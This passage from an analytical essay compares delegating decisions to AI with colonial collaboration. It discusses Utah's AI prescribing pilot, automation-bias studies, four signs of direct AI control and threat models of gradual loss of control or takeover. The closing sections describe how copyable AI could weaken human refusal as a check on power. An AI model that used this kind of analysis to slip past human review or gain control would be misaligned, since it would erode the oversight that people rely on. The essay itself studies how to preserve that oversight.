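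The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. A company that saves the $5 while patients suffer most of the harm will remove the reviewer too early, much as investors could favour annexation when taxpayers paid for it. Liability law could correct this by making the company pay for the mistakes.

### When people hand over authority

Utah's pilot follows a route that Robinson's theory hardly covers, because nobody has to fail. Physicians approve the first prescriptions, and if the pilot goes to plan they review less and less. Each reduction in review may be sensible by itself, since approving thousands of prescriptions that are nearly always right wastes a doctor's time. The closest historical parallels are people who asked for foreign rule, such as the settlers in Hawaii and the rulers of Duala, but they wanted protection and were not rewarding good service.

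A good record can mislead the people who rely on it. Doctronic's figure of 99 per cent agreement means that its system and the physicians disagreed about one plan in 100. At that rate, there would be 100 disagreements in 10,000 renewals. The figure does not show who was right when they disagreed or how serious the disagreements were.

Experiments also suggest that people may stop exercising their authority before anyone takes it away. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were free to ignore the suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy in the most experienced group fell from about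 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Evidence from courts shows that people do override algorithms, though often without improving the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who received computer predictions of which defendants would misbehave if released before trial. When they overrode the recommendation, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10 per cent did better.

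Together these findings make it hard to decide when to hand over authority. If most overrides make a decision worse, an institution has a good reason to limit them. But a reviewer who has learned to trust the AI will also miss many of its mistakes. Both studies are from 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. As its advice gets better, following it becomes more reasonable, so overrides should become rarer. A low override rate can therefore mean either that the AI is usually right or that nobody is really checking, and an institution can tell which only by using cases with a known right answer.

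### Telling the routes apart

Any of these routes could lead to the same change in who decides, so a historian of AI would need evidence from before the change to tell which one occurred. If intermediaries failed, there should be earlier records of refusals, backlogs or misconduct. If cost was the reason, the people would have been doing their work as well as ever while the price of replacing them fell. If people handed over authority after AI performed well, there should be records of test results and steadily lighter review, as in Utah.

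The distinction matters for prevention. Better pay and training for officials might stop a breakdown, but they would do nothing about a fall in the price of AI, and higher pay would make replacing officials more attractive. A legal requirement for human approval would prevent replacement to save money, as long as legislators kept the law, but it would do much less to stop people from approving everything they see.

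### Four signs of direct control

Historians argued for decades about whether Britain controlled Argentina, partly because they had not first agreed on what counted as control. Institutions that use AI could avoid some of that confusion by recording four things now.

The simplest test is who executes a decision. An AI that drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign has influence. If the pharmacy fills the prescription without a doctor's signature, the AI has direct control of that step. An auditor can check this in any office's records without guessing anyone's intentions.

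It is harder to establish who can refuse. The person needs enough time and information to judge the case, must be able to stop the action before it takes effect, and should not risk dismissal for doing so. An institution can test its reviewers by slipping in cases with known mistakes, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Roughly,

*chance that a person stops a bad action = share reviewed beforehand × share of bad actions the reviewer rejects*

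If reviewers rejected 45 per cent of the bad cases they saw, they would stop 45 per cent of all bad cases by seeing every case in advance, but only about 22 per cent by seeing half. In Utah, physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance after the first 100 patients, so from then on they have no chance of stopping a bad one beforehand, however careful they are. They can still help later patients by reporting what went wrong.

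The third sign is who controls the bank accounts, passwords and computers that nobody can act without. An AI that recommends payments is like Robert Hart, who only assessed China's customs duties, while one that can move the money is closer to Francis Aglen, who held the revenue. A company that owns the only computers that can run a public service may have this control even though it is a supplier under its contract.

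Finally, people may no longer be able to do the task without the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect both companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. An office can test for this by switching the AI off for a week each year and measuring how much of the work its staff can still do. If they can't do it, nobody will dare to use the right to dismiss the AI.

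| Sign | Utah's acne pilot after 500 patients | Albanian procurement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who executes? | The AI issues the prescription | Human officials |
| Who can refuse beforehand? | No physician; the patient can decline the treatment | Human officials |
| Who holds the money or keys? | The company runs the service; the state controls the permission | The government and its agency |
| Could people resume the task? | Yes, since doctors still treat acne elsewhere | Yes, since they still do it |

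By the first two signs, the Utah pilot counts as direct control of a very small area of medicine. By the other two, it is still easy to reverse, and it ends after a year unless the state extends it. This is much less worrying than a system in which people still sign every decision but couldn't do the work themselves and depend on a single supplier. Who holds the keys and whether people are losing their skills therefore deserve more attention than whether a person signs.

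### Where the comparison with empire fails

Britain had a government that could decide to annex a country, even if its governors sometimes acted first, but AI systems may share no purpose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. A prescribing system in Utah and a procurement system in Albania have no shared goal of governing anyone. People could still lose control to thousands of separate systems, but nobody would have taken over the way the United States took over Hawaii, and there would be no government to negotiate with or break away from.

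AI systems that do serve a purpose may be serving their owner's. Diella has no rights or powers apart from those of the officials who use it, and the $4.99 goes to the company, Nolla Health. Transferring a decision from doctors to a company's AI mainly moves power to the company. This is closer to what Davidson and colleagues fear, a small group using AI to take power, than to a takeover by AI itself. Legal ownership also gives courts someone to hold liable and governments someone to license. It would offer less protection if the owner could no longer understand or control the system.

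People are also the principals of AI systems, who set the task and should be able to end it, as well as the intermediaries through whom the AI acts. Collaborators never had that authority in an empire. Wajid Ali Shah could not vote in British elections or dismiss the governor-general. Utah's legislators created the office that permits AI prescribing and can abolish it, and citizens elect the legislators. The better comparison is with the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, whose foreign chiefs worked for the Chinese state. The risk there was that a hired servant would become too important to overrule. China did dismiss one of these chiefs, Aglen, but it had another qualified candidate and an organization that kept working without him.

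The last difference makes AI more dangerous than the comparison suggests. In Robinson's theory, colonial governments had too few Europeans to rule without local help, so nationalists could end colonial rule by persuading people to stop cooperating. Most colonies became independent this way. A developer can copy an AI system as many times as its computers allow. If copies could do the work of the clerks, tax collectors and soldiers, a general refusal to cooperate might no longer bring the government down. AI systems still depend on people to build power stations, make chips and repair machines, so they are not close to making human cooperation unnecessary today.
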